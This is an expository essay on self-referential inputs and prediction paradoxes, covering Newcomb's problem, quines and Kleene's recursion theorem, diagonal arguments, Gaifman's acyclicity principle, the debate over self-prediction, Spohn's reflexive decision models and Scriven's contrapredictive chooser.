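# Inputs that describe the agent reading them: self-reference and circularity in Newcomb-style problems

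## How an input can describe the agent that reads it

An input is self-referential when its meaning or truth depends on the agent that reads it, because the input contains, runs or predicts that agent. An agent here is any procedure that reads an input and returns an action. Problems with such inputs appear in philosophy, logic, game theory and learning theory, and they all raise the question of when such an input can exist and what the agent can learn from it. The input can contain the agent's complete description, but it cannot in general give the agent a way to compute its own output, or a true statement of what that output will be.

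### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a strong record examined the person, put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The person knows all this, but not what the predictor predicted.

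| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice people make. One-boxers then average R × $1,000,000, and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxers average more when R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The opposing argument is that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

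Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so it one-boxes. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best causal effects, so it two-boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between auspicious and efficacious acts. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from its standpoint before reading anything. A policy specifies what the agent would do on each possible input. A UDT agent also one-boxes, provided the prediction tracks its policy closely enough.

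People have never agreed on the answer to Newcomb's problem. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox: 89 favored taking one box, 37 favored taking both, five favored some form of cheating, and 17 thought the conditions were impossible or the predictor was a contradiction. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) writes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

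The 17 doubters had a point, and Neal's reply depends on how accurate the predictor has to be. Moderate accuracy needs only statistical patterns among people, and Neal describes set-ups that could be built with present-day technology. Near-perfect accuracy, Neal argues, would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) reaches the same conclusion. It calls the prediction task "you-complete", meaning that anything that solved it reliably would have to contain a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of the chooser. The problem the chooser reads would then refer to a running copy of the chooser. Neal adds that, on a functionalist view of consciousness, people in this position cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation, and that even CDT then recommends taking one box.

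Some agents can be predicted without a copy. For example, anyone can predict a program whose whole text is "take one box" by reading it. Predicting a human being, however, plausibly does require a copy.

### A text that rebuilds itself

The question can be stated exactly for programs, because a program is already a text. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard coding, in which any executable agent, such as a model checkpoint with its inference code, is a finite binary string, and any such string can serve as a natural number p. φₚ(x) denotes the output of program p on input x, and is undefined if the program runs forever. Since programs are strings and take strings as input, a program can read its own text.

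The difficulty starts when an input has to mention itself. Suppose an input should mean "agent A, run on this very input". Quoting A is easy enough. Quoting the input inside itself is impossible, because a proper part of a finite string is always shorter than the whole. So the input has to carry instructions for generating its own text. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, shows how to do this. In Python, 41 characters suffice:

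```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template, and `%r` marks a slot in it. The final command fills the slot with a quotation of the template and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one. The result is the original line. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) explains the trick as two machines, Alice and Bob, that print each other. Alice stores a description of Bob and prints it. Bob recovers Alice by working out which machine would have printed the description he receives. Only one machine has to store the other, so the text doesn't need to be infinitely long.

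Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes the trick. Let f be any computable function that always halts and converts program numbers into program numbers. Then some program e behaves exactly as program f(e) does (φₑ = φ_f(e)). *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2026) gives a short proof. For each number x, let q(x) be the program that first runs program x on the number x and, if this produces a number v, then runs program v on the actual input. Writing down q(x) only requires editing text, so q is computable even when the runs it describes never finish. Applying q and then f is therefore also computable, so some program b does it. Set e = q(b). Then e first runs b on b, which produces f(q(b)) = f(e), and then runs program f(e) on the actual input.

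The two programs behave identically but may have different text. For example, the function f(n) = n + 1 changes every number, but the theorem still gives two consecutively numbered programs that compute the same function.

A programmer can therefore begin any program, including an agent's, with the line "let t be my own complete source code" and be sure that a working version exists. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) concludes more generally that any system capable of universal computation can hold a complete description of itself.

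The same device produces the input that seemed impossible. Assume the language has a command `run(a, x)` that runs the program text `a` on the input `x` and returns its answer. With A's text in place of the dots, the input is:

```
a = '...'; s = 'a = %r; s = %r; print(run(a, s %% (a, s)))'; print(run(a, s % (a, s)))
```

Running this line rebuilds the line, passes it to an agent A and prints A's answer. When A receives the line as input, it is reading a description of itself reading that line.

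### Does it fit?

A program can read an input that contains its own full text and more, because a program's length doesn't limit the length of its input. A two-line program, for example, can count the letters in a novel. If A is 1,000 characters long, the line above is 1,083 characters long, plus a few if A's text contains quotation marks or line breaks, so it fits easily in an input of 1,200 characters. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that self-description tends to double the code, since each function appears once in the working part and once in the description. Most of this duplication can be avoided. Here A appears only as quoted data, which `run` executes, so only the short frame around it appears twice.

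The objection does hold for an agent whose input limit is shorter than its own text. If a 1,000-character agent accepts at most 500 characters, no input can quote it in full. Unless a shorter program behaves identically, the input can only name the agent, as in "the agent now reading this". A name is enough for self-reference as long as something outside the input determines what the name refers to. *The gate of self-address* (Sifnaios, 2026) adds one symbol, ASK, to a simple language. The symbol's value is a judge's verdict on the system in which the symbol occurs. The rule for evaluating ASK supplies the self-reference, so the language needs no quotation or quine. The word "you" in Newcomb's problem works in much the same way.

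*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties facing agents that live inside the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. It may still be able to store a compact program that generates the environment. In the survey's toy examples, the agent's code and the universe's code refer to each other by quining.

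### Having a description and knowing the output

An input can easily contain a description of the agent, but the agent must also recognise the description as its own. This is simple only for an exact copy, which the agent can compare character by character with the text that Kleene's theorem provides. Reworded copies are harder to recognise, even when the original program does nothing but output 0. For any program e and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs e on x and outputs 0 if that run ever stops. Higuchi shows that this new program is equivalent to "always output 0" exactly when e halts on x. A tool that could recognise every program equivalent to "always output 0" would therefore solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no program can do.

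This matters for Newcomb's problem because a predictor may well compute the agent's answer in a different way than the agent does. *Towards a New Decision Theory* says that if a subroutine S′ always gives the same output as the agent's own code S, the agent should count the effects of S′ among the consequences of its choice. The post leaves the task of discovering that S′ is equivalent to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which nobody had built.

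An agent can also run the description of itself. If it starts by simulating itself on its present input, the simulated agent does the same, and so on, so no level ever returns an answer. The same regress can arise in any version of Newcomb's problem in which the world is a program that calls the agent. Zhang and colleagues, following the logician Cutland, get a program that really does simulate itself by capping the simulation at T steps. Simulating each step takes at least one step, and the agent has other work to do as well, so its full run lasts longer than T steps and the simulation covers only the beginning of it.

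An agent can have its own text, recognise it and run part of it without knowing what it will output. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* warns against confusing determinism with predictability. In this case, the text and the input determine the output, but the agent has no shortcut for predicting it.

It isn't obvious that a shortcut would help an agent that is still deciding what to do. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives the agent its source code S and an input X and asks which output Y it should return. The agent can't settle this by running S, because the question is what S ought to be. Demski and Garrabrant use ordinary probability to illustrate a separate problem with certainty. If an agent is sure that it will not take some action, it gives that action probability zero, and the expected value of taking it becomes 0/0.

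### The diagonal argument

Even a cleverer agent can't avoid these problems for at least one input. Let A be a solver that reads the description of a computation and must answer 1 if the computation prints 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing `run(...)` with `1 - run(...)` in both places in the self-describing line above gives a 1,091-character input, D, which means "run A on this input and return the opposite".

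If A answers 1, D prints 0, and if A answers 0, D prints 1, so A is wrong either way. If A never answers, D never prints, so the correct answer is 0, which A fails to give. Improving A does not help, because D would then contain the improved version.

This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds an object which does the opposite of whatever is said about it. The name comes from a table with programs as rows and inputs as columns. Reversing every entry on the diagonal gives a new row that differs from row n at column n, so it appears nowhere in the table. Lawvere's theorem, the subject of Higuchi's survey, is the most general form of this pattern. Moser and colleagues apply it to automated gates that must approve a software update exactly when it is an improvement. For any such gate, they construct an update that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. Sifnaios finds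 a single test case, fixed in advance, on which every possible judge gives a false verdict, leaves a case out or gives no verdict.

D is an ordinary program, and if A halts on it, D has a definite output. A second solver B can run A, reverse the answer and be right about D every time. A cannot give that reversed answer itself, and B will have a troublesome input of its own.

The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is false if it is true and true if it is false. If every sentence must be either true or false, no one can consistently assign it a truth value. Higuchi uses it to derive Tarski's result that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for all the sentences of its own language. An agent can create a similar problem by reading a statement of its own output, 0 or 1, and then returning the other value. Any such statement it reads will be false, however well an outsider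 knows its code. Newcomb's predictor avoids this problem by keeping the prediction in a closed box.

### Fixed points and randomising

Let g be the function that takes the announced answer to the answer the agent then gives. There are exactly four such functions, and the contrary agent is described by one of them. An announced answer x is consistent if it is still correct after the agent has read it, which means that g(x) = x, so x is a fixed point of g.

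| Agent | Output after reading "0" | Output after reading "1" | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always returns 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does as announced | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | none |

Three failures recur in problems of this kind, and the last two rows show the first two. A problem may have no consistent answer, or it may have several, with nothing in the problem to determine which is correct. "This sentence is true" has the second failure, because it can consistently be called either true or false. The third failure is a computation that never ends, which happens when the agent tries to work out the announcement by running itself.

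Probabilities remove the first failure in a large class of cases. Suppose the announcement is a number p, the probability that the agent returns 1, and let f(p) be the probability that the agent returns 1 after reading it. The announcement is consistent if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, a consistent p always exists, by the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. To prove this, note that f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so by continuity it equals zero for some p in [0,1]. For the contrary agent, f(p) = 1 − p, and the consistent announcement is 1/2. Sifnaios gets the same number by a different method. If the judge keeps revising its verdict on the self-querying case, the verdicts alternate forever, and their long-run average is 1/2.

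Without continuity, a fixed point may not exist. For example, an agent that always returns 1 when p is at most 1/2, and always returns 0 when p is larger, has no fixed point. Agents that maximise a payoff often switch abruptly like this, because a tiny change in p can change which action is best. The usual fix is to let the agent mix its actions in any proportion at the value of p where the best action changes. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, rely on a similar freedom to answer borderline questions at random. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is unique. If f(p) = p², the announcements 0 and 1 are both consistent, and if f(p) = p, every announcement is consistent.

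Randomising does not help a solver that must report a fixed fact. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that flips coins, always halts, and errs with probability at most 1/3. A deterministic program could run through all the coin sequences the gate could use, compute the exact probability of approval, and give the majority answer. The diagonal argument has already ruled out such a program, because it would never err. Randomising does not help the chooser in Nozick's statement of Newcomb's problem either, because under the rules the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the person will decide by some random event.

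## A bonus for choosing irrationally

The contrary agent of the previous section is programmed to return the opposite of whatever it reads. An ordinary person who only wants more money can end up in the same position if the payoff depends on the person's reasons for choosing. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) describes several such cases and proposes a rule for reasoning about them.

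### The Irrational Man

Mr Z. shows Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam may take only the left box or both. Before Adam chooses, Mr Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Adam believes that Mr Z. is serious, completely trustworthy and a perfect reasoner.

A choice is rational here if Adam believes that no alternative would gain him more, and irrational if he believes that some alternative would. Either choice can be rational or irrational, depending on what Adam believes as he chooses.

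| | Adam believes this is his best choice | Adam believes the other choice is better |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | $110 |
| Take both boxes | $20 | $120 |

Without the promise, Adam would take both boxes. With it, he notices that taking one box looks irrational and should therefore pay $110. But if he takes one box because he expects $110, he is acting rationally by doing what he thinks will gain him most, so he forfeits the bonus and leaves with $10. He might then try taking both boxes as the irrational choice, expecting $120, but choosing them to win the bonus would also be rational, so he would get only $20.

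Adam concludes that he can't earn the bonus by trying, so he dismisses the promise and goes back to comparing $20 with $10. Taking both boxes is now the only rational choice. But that makes taking one box irrational, so it would earn the bonus, and Adam is back where he started. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because if tossing is rational, it earns no bonus and averages $15, less than the $20 from taking both boxes.

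Gaifman models the puzzle on the liar sentence, with "rational" in place of "true" and "irrational" in place of "false". A common reply to the liar is that the sentence is neither true nor false. The strengthened liar, "This sentence is not true", seems to defeat this reply, because if it is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it states. Adam's reasoning has the same form when he dismisses the promise and then returns to the loop.

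Gaifman answers both the same way. The truth of the strengthened liar depends only on its own truth, so evaluating it is circular. It therefore has no truth conditions, and nobody can argue from what it appears to state. Similarly, Mr Z.'s promise gives a rational agent no condition to reason with. Adam can't infer that the worse choice would satisfy it, so he takes both boxes and keeps his $20.

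The liar sentence never acquires a truth value, but once Adam has chosen, anyone can check whether he met Mr Z.'s condition. If he takes one box on a whim, while believing that two would be better, Mr Z. owes him $100. Only Adam has to disregard the promise, and only while he is deliberating. Gaifman compares this with Moore's paradox, in which anyone except Moore can assert that there is a finch in the garden and that Moore doesn't believe it.

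Some people suggested to Gaifman that the game is inconsistent. If Adam maximises his payoff by winning the bonus, and wins the bonus only by failing to maximise his payoff, then he maximises it exactly when he doesn't. Gaifman replies that this contradiction follows only if a rational Adam can win the bonus, and he can't. The most he can get is $20, by taking both boxes. The table supports this reply because every cell has a definite payoff, so Mr Z. could run the game if he had some way of reading Adam's beliefs. But Adam can't select a cell in the right-hand column for its payoff, because doing so puts him in the left-hand column.

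### The Rational Man

Now suppose Mr Z. promises the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. This is the counterpart of "This sentence is true", and the circularity is harmless. According to Gaifman, the bonus gives Adam no extra reason to take both boxes. If the second box is hard to open, Adam should spend no more than $10 on opening it. If he pays someone $11 to open it, he acts irrationally and loses the bonus.

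The definition of rationality alone doesn't give this result, because it allows two consistent answers. If Adam believes that paying the $11 will earn him the bonus and that taking one box won't, he believes that paying is his best choice. Paying is then rational, and he gets the bonus. The opposite belief would confirm itself in the same way, so Gaifman needs a further rule to choose between the two answers. His rule leaves the bonus out of Adam's reasons, so Adam compares a gain of $10 with a cost of $11.

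### Cassandra's paradox

A similar circle can arise without an odd promise. Clive, a friend but not a close one, asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it in a couple of weeks with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. She then meets Cassandra, who has a strong record of predicting people's behaviour. Cassandra warns her that Clive will probably not keep his promise, and predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

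Eve's utilities are 13 if Clive repays with interest, 7 if he repays without interest, −16 if the money is lost, and 0 if she refuses to lend. Her probabilities for the three outcomes of lending are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so lending has an expected utility of 8.9. Cassandra's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which give −3.3. Eve averages the two sets of probabilities, with weights that depend on each person's record.

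| Weights (Eve / Cassandra) | Repaid with interest | Repaid without interest | Lost | Expected utility of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | +0.36 |

Eve starts with the weights in the first row. Lending is worth 0.30 × 13 + 0.28 × 7 − 0.42 × 16 = −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing falsifies Cassandra's prediction that Eve would lend, which damages Cassandra's record and lowers her weight to, say, 0.7. Lending is now worth +0.36, so Eve should lend. But lending fulfils the prediction and raises Cassandra's weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse again, and neither choice stays justified once she makes it.

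The circle depends on how much a single prediction changes the weights. Lending breaks even when Cassandra's weight is 8.9/12.2, or about 0.73. If the failed prediction lowered her weight only to 0.75, Eve could refuse without regret.

Cruder rules can produce the same circle. Suppose Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise lends. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record becomes seven out of nine (78%), so she no longer qualifies and Eve should have lent. If Eve lends, the record becomes eight out of nine (89%), so Cassandra still qualifies and Eve should have refused.

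In Gaifman's solution, Eve may use Cassandra's past record but may not add her current choice to it. She can't rely on an expert when making a choice and also treat that choice as evidence about the expert. Cassandra's weight therefore stays at 0.8, and Eve refuses. The failed prediction counts against Cassandra only in later decisions.

### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman derives these solutions from what he calls the acyclicity principle. He writes a choice in the form "I make A true, for reasons R". R can mention A, but "it should not refer, directly or indirectly, to the choosing of A". When there are several options, the reasons can mention each one but can't depend essentially on the act of choosing among them. Adam may reason that $20 is more than $10, but not that taking both boxes for that reason would be rational and would therefore cost him the bonus.

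The principle has an exception for signalling. Someone may drive to the airport to meet a friend who needs no help, to show the friend that they chose to come. This reason refers to the choosing, but only as something the friend will have beliefs about. Gaifman allows such reasons when the effect on the other person's beliefs matters to the chooser's reasoning. The exception would even let Adam take one box to look irrational, in an attempt to trick a less capable Mr Z. who doesn't know that Adam has heard about the bonus.

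Besides the paradoxes, Gaifman supports the principle by arguing that people can bring about an action but not their own reasons for it. If Mr Z. pays Adam $100 for doing A, Adam has a reason to do A. If Mr Z. pays him for choosing to do A, Adam should do A and make it look deliberate. But if Mr Z. uses a device that detects Adam's real intentions, pretending isn't enough, and Gaifman thinks it incoherent to ask Adam to form an intention for the sake of having it.

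Following Gaifman's principle doesn't remove every circle. In an ancient puzzle, a crocodile steals a baby and promises to return it if the parents correctly predict what the crocodile will do. IFLScience's *What logic and game theory says about the crocodile paradox* reports an analysis by Gerogiorgakis, who treats the puzzle as a game. The parents will not regret predicting that the crocodile will eat the baby, whatever it then does. But if it does eat the baby, their prediction is correct and it has to return the baby. Gerogiorgakis argues that the choice is therefore still cyclic. The circle is in the crocodile's promise, which nobody could keep, so it remains even if the parents' reasons don't mention their own choosing.

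### Can agents predict their own choices?

An agent's estimate of how likely it is to choose A refers to its choosing A, so the acyclicity principle excludes the estimate from deliberation. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had already defended this conclusion. The Levi-Spohn thesis is that an agent can't assign probabilities to its own choice while it is deliberating.

An agent's opinions about other events can also commit her to a probability for her own choice. Suppose Eve thinks that Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice she makes, and is 70% sure that the opaque box is full. If p is the probability that she takes one box, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.7, so p = 0.75. To prevent this, Gaifman requires an agent's choices to be probabilistically independent of any event that she judges they have no bearing on.

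Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues for the thesis with a bet. Suppose Adam prefers option a to option b, and someone offers him a bet that pays $1 if he chooses a. At any price below $1, he does best by buying the bet and choosing a, so his fair price is $1. If fair prices measure probabilities, Adam must be certain that he will choose a. Levi holds that an option must be something the agent still considers possible, so b is no longer an option. Only the best options remain, and the rules of rational choice have nothing to exclude. Levi grants that an agent could have such probabilities without contradicting itself, but following an earlier argument of Spohn's, he considers them useless, because Adam needs to know how good each option is, and that doesn't depend on how likely he is to choose it.

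Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* rejects the link between probabilities and fair prices. Hájek is confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident after accepting a bet that paid a million dollars for doing so. Agents may also doubt that they will choose rationally, or may need time to work out which option is best. Someone who is certain of ordering red wine can still order white.

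Hájek adds that the thesis would create gaps in other beliefs. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, he can't assign a probability to her worrying, because it would equal the probability of his choosing Iraq. Onlookers could still estimate what he will do, although he usually has better evidence than they do.

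Some decision theories make use of an agent's probabilities for its own options. Hájek cites Skyrms and Arntzenius, who treat deliberation as repeatedly revising these probabilities. Suppose a reliable predictor has hidden $100 in whichever of two boxes it expected Adam to leave. If Adam thinks he is 80% likely to take the left box, the money is about 80% likely to be in the right one. He therefore becomes more inclined to take the right box, and he keeps revising until he thinks he is 50% likely to take each. If the Levi-Spohn thesis were correct, Adam couldn't reason this way.

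Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that much of the dispute is about words. A satellite navigator has no current route while it is recalculating, and nobody finds that troubling. Similarly, someone making up their mind may have only an old estimate of what they will do, and it doesn't matter much whether we still call it a probability. Liu and Price defend the narrower claim that a hotel guest who is asked whether they will have toast, and is still making up their mind, can answer only by deciding. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes a decision, which gives people a view of their future based on reasons for acting, from a prediction, which is based on evidence of what is likely.

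Liu and Price point out that the two sides agree more than they seem to. Joyce allows agents to assign probabilities to their own actions, but still calls it fallacious to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". This narrower claim is more convincing than a complete ban on such probabilities, which would make the agent ignore useful information in the hidden $100 case. The Irrational Man doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled, because Adam's circular reasoning involves no probabilities.

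### Gaifman's answer to Newcomb's problem

The acyclicity principle seems to favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Eve's choice has no bearing on what is in the opaque box, the box is equally likely to be full either way, and taking both gains her an extra $1,000. Gaifman nevertheless recommends taking one box, because he holds that her choice does have a bearing on what is in it.

Gaifman sets aside the predictor and imagines that Eve has played and watched many rounds. People who took one box nearly always found the million, and people who took both nearly always found the opaque box empty. Gaifman argues that this evidence prevents Eve from maintaining that her choice makes no difference, even though the contents are already settled and she knows of no way her choice could affect them. The philosopher David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, replied that such a game rewards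 irrational people. Gaifman answers that the game differs from one that penalises intelligence, because people can't help being intelligent but anyone can take one box.

The principle therefore doesn't settle the problem by itself. The answer depends on what counts as having a bearing, and Gaifman gives no general test for this.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Lewis argued that if the players are similar, each player's choice can be good evidence of the other's. With payoffs in the same ratio as Newcomb's, this evidence favours cooperation once the average chance that their choices match exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as for Newcomb's predictor. Gaifman objects that similarity isn't correlation. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land heads about equally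 often, but neither toss gives any information about the other. The analogy fails for two copies of a deterministic program, which always return the same output when they receive the same input.

Levi instead concludes from the ban on self-prediction that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's accuracy to be the share of its predictions that come true, but the chooser needs the probability that the box is full given each choice. The two can differ widely. Suppose the predictor expects 100 people to take one box and 900 to take both, and 90% of each group does as expected. Then 180 people take one box, but only 90 of them find the million. To convert one figure into the other, the chooser needs to know how often the predictor makes each prediction. Combined with the predictor's accuracy, that implies a probability for the chooser's own action, which the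 ban rules out. The objection disappears if the problem states the accuracy separately for people who take one box and people who take both, since Levi accepts probabilities that are conditional on an option.

### Spohn's reflexive decision models

Spohn had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but he later changed his mind without giving up causal decision theory. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn argues that the usual models of Newcomb's problem include the action but leave out the decision itself, which is the state of beliefs, desires and intentions that causes the action. He calls a model that includes this state a reflexive decision model.

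He introduces the idea with Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a person $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the person keeps the money whether or not they drink. By noon, the person has nothing to gain by drinking, so it seems that a rational person can't intend to do it. But in Spohn's reflexive model, the decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, the best decision is to drink, and the person then drinks without reconsidering.

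Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the decision causes both the prediction and the action, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box. CDT then recommends deciding to take one box.

Removing the decision from the model doesn't change the result. The action and the prediction are both effects of the decision, so they remain correlated when it is removed, and the reduced model needs an arrow between them. Spohn draws the arrow from the action to the prediction, although the prediction came first. The arrow represents the missing decision's influence on both, not backward causation. With this arrow, the standard calculation of expected utility favours taking one box.

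This works only if the decision itself is the common cause. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Then someone with the desire gains nothing by abstaining. If the desire causes the cancer, it is better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. Eells's 1982 analysis, which Spohn discusses, places the common cause in Newcomb's problem further back, like the gene in the smoking case. People who know their own state of mind then learn nothing more about the prediction from their action, and should take both boxes. The right choice can therefore depend on whether the predictor detects the decision or only something that led to it.

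Timing is a greater difficulty, because the scientist asks for an early decision but people usually hear about Newcomb's boxes only after the predictor has acted. Spohn suggests that they may have been committed to taking one box all along without having thought about it, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. Neal cites Viger and colleagues (2019) for the similar view that the final choice results from a process that began before the prediction. The commitment also has to be final, because if people can reconsider in front of the boxes, their new decision comes too late to affect the prediction, and CDT again recommends taking both.

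Spohn keeps part of his old ban on self-prediction. In a reflexive model, the agent assigns probabilities to its own actions and is certain of its present state of mind. But the reflexive model represents this state of mind only as the reduced model, which leaves out the present decision and any probabilities for the actions that decision governs, so the reflexive model doesn't have to contain all of itself. The reduced model still includes everything the agent needs to choose, so agents can predict their own actions, but these predictions play no part in the choice.

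Although Gaifman and Spohn both recommend taking one box, Gaifman's principle seems to forbid Spohn's reasoning. Spohn's agent decides to drink the toxin because the scanner will register the decision, and this reason refers to the act of choosing. The scanner does the same job as the device on Adam's head, and Gaifman calls trying to influence such a device incoherent. The exception for signalling doesn't clearly apply, because a scanner has no beliefs. It might apply to Newcomb's predictor, which does form a belief about the choice.

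## A prediction shown to the person it is about

Newcomb's predictor keeps its forecast in a closed box until the person has chosen. If it had to announce the forecast first, the agent would read either "you will do 1" or "you will do 2" before acting. As before, the agent has one of four policies. Each of the two constant policies would make only one of the announcements true. The compliant policy would make either one true, so the predictor would in effect choose the action. The contrary policy would make both false.

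The four policies average one true announcement each. The average is the same for any number of actions n, because each of the n announcements is true for 1/n of the policies. The share of policies with no true announcement is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25% for two actions, about 30% for three, and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows.

### Scriven's contrary chooser

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a contrary chooser can defeat even an unannounced prediction. He called people contrapredictive if they value surprising the predictor more than the difference in value between their best and worst options. If the options are worth $10 and $20, someone who values surprise at more than $10 will take the $10 if that proves the predictor wrong.

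Such a person could choose at random among n options, which leaves the predictor a 1/n chance of being right. Scriven's chooser tries to do better by working out the prediction and then doing something else.

The proof assumes that the chooser knows all the information the predictor uses and can work out what follows from it before choosing. Suppose the information is true and implies that the chooser will take option a. The chooser infers that the predictor expects a, and takes something else. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the assumption that the information is true. So the information either contains an error or implies no prediction. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can derive it.

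An onlooker who predicts the opposite of whatever the predictor says may still be wrong, because the chooser can treat the onlooker as one more predictor to defeat. However, a chooser with n options can be sure of defeating only n − 1 predictors at once. With two options, if two predictors disagree, one of them will be right.

Some critics replied that if we knew everything about a person, the person would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment. A predictor announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven does the opposite. Each guess has a one-in-two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. Scriven concluded that determinism doesn't make every choice predictable, even in principle, although we could still explain the choice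 afterwards.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden assumption in the proof. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough time and computing power to finish the prediction, and the chooser needs enough to finish duplicating it. The proof assumes that both can finish. They call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

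The predictor and the chooser can't both finish simulating each other's calculations if a simulation always takes more steps than the calculation it simulates, because each would need more steps than the other. A predictor with 2,000 steps can predict a chooser who uses 1,000, and the chooser runs out of steps before finding out the prediction. If the chooser has 3,000 steps, the predictor may run out instead.

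Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser it cannot predict. Scriven wanted a single chooser whom no predictor could predict, which is a much stronger claim. The diagonal argument has a similar limit, because it builds a new input for each solver.

Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't make the proof work, because the predictor could have unlimited time too. If they can't both finish, neither ever stops calculating. Lewis and Richardson say that endless calculation is impossible even in principle.

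Their objection works only for predictions that the chooser has to work out. Someone who reads "you will turn left" has nothing to work out and can turn right.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

Forecasts about crowds can defeat themselves in the same way. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy.

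Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon, both from 1954, showed that this doesn't follow. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of their argument. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y = R(ŷ) the outcome, where R describes how people react. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). When ŷ and y lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, such a forecast always exists, by the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

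Simon's paper was about elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Suppose Alice would win 62% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point above 50% that a forecast gives her lowers her actual share by half a point. If the forecast is 62%, she loses 6 points and gets 56%. If it is 56%, she loses 3 points and gets 59%. If it is 58%, she loses 4 points and gets 58%, so the forecast comes true.

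To find this figure, the pollster needs to know how voters will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the pollster must therefore know how much voters will believe the forecast. If Alice's voters reacted half as strongly, the correct forecast would be 59.6%. A correct forecast may therefore exist even if no one can find it.

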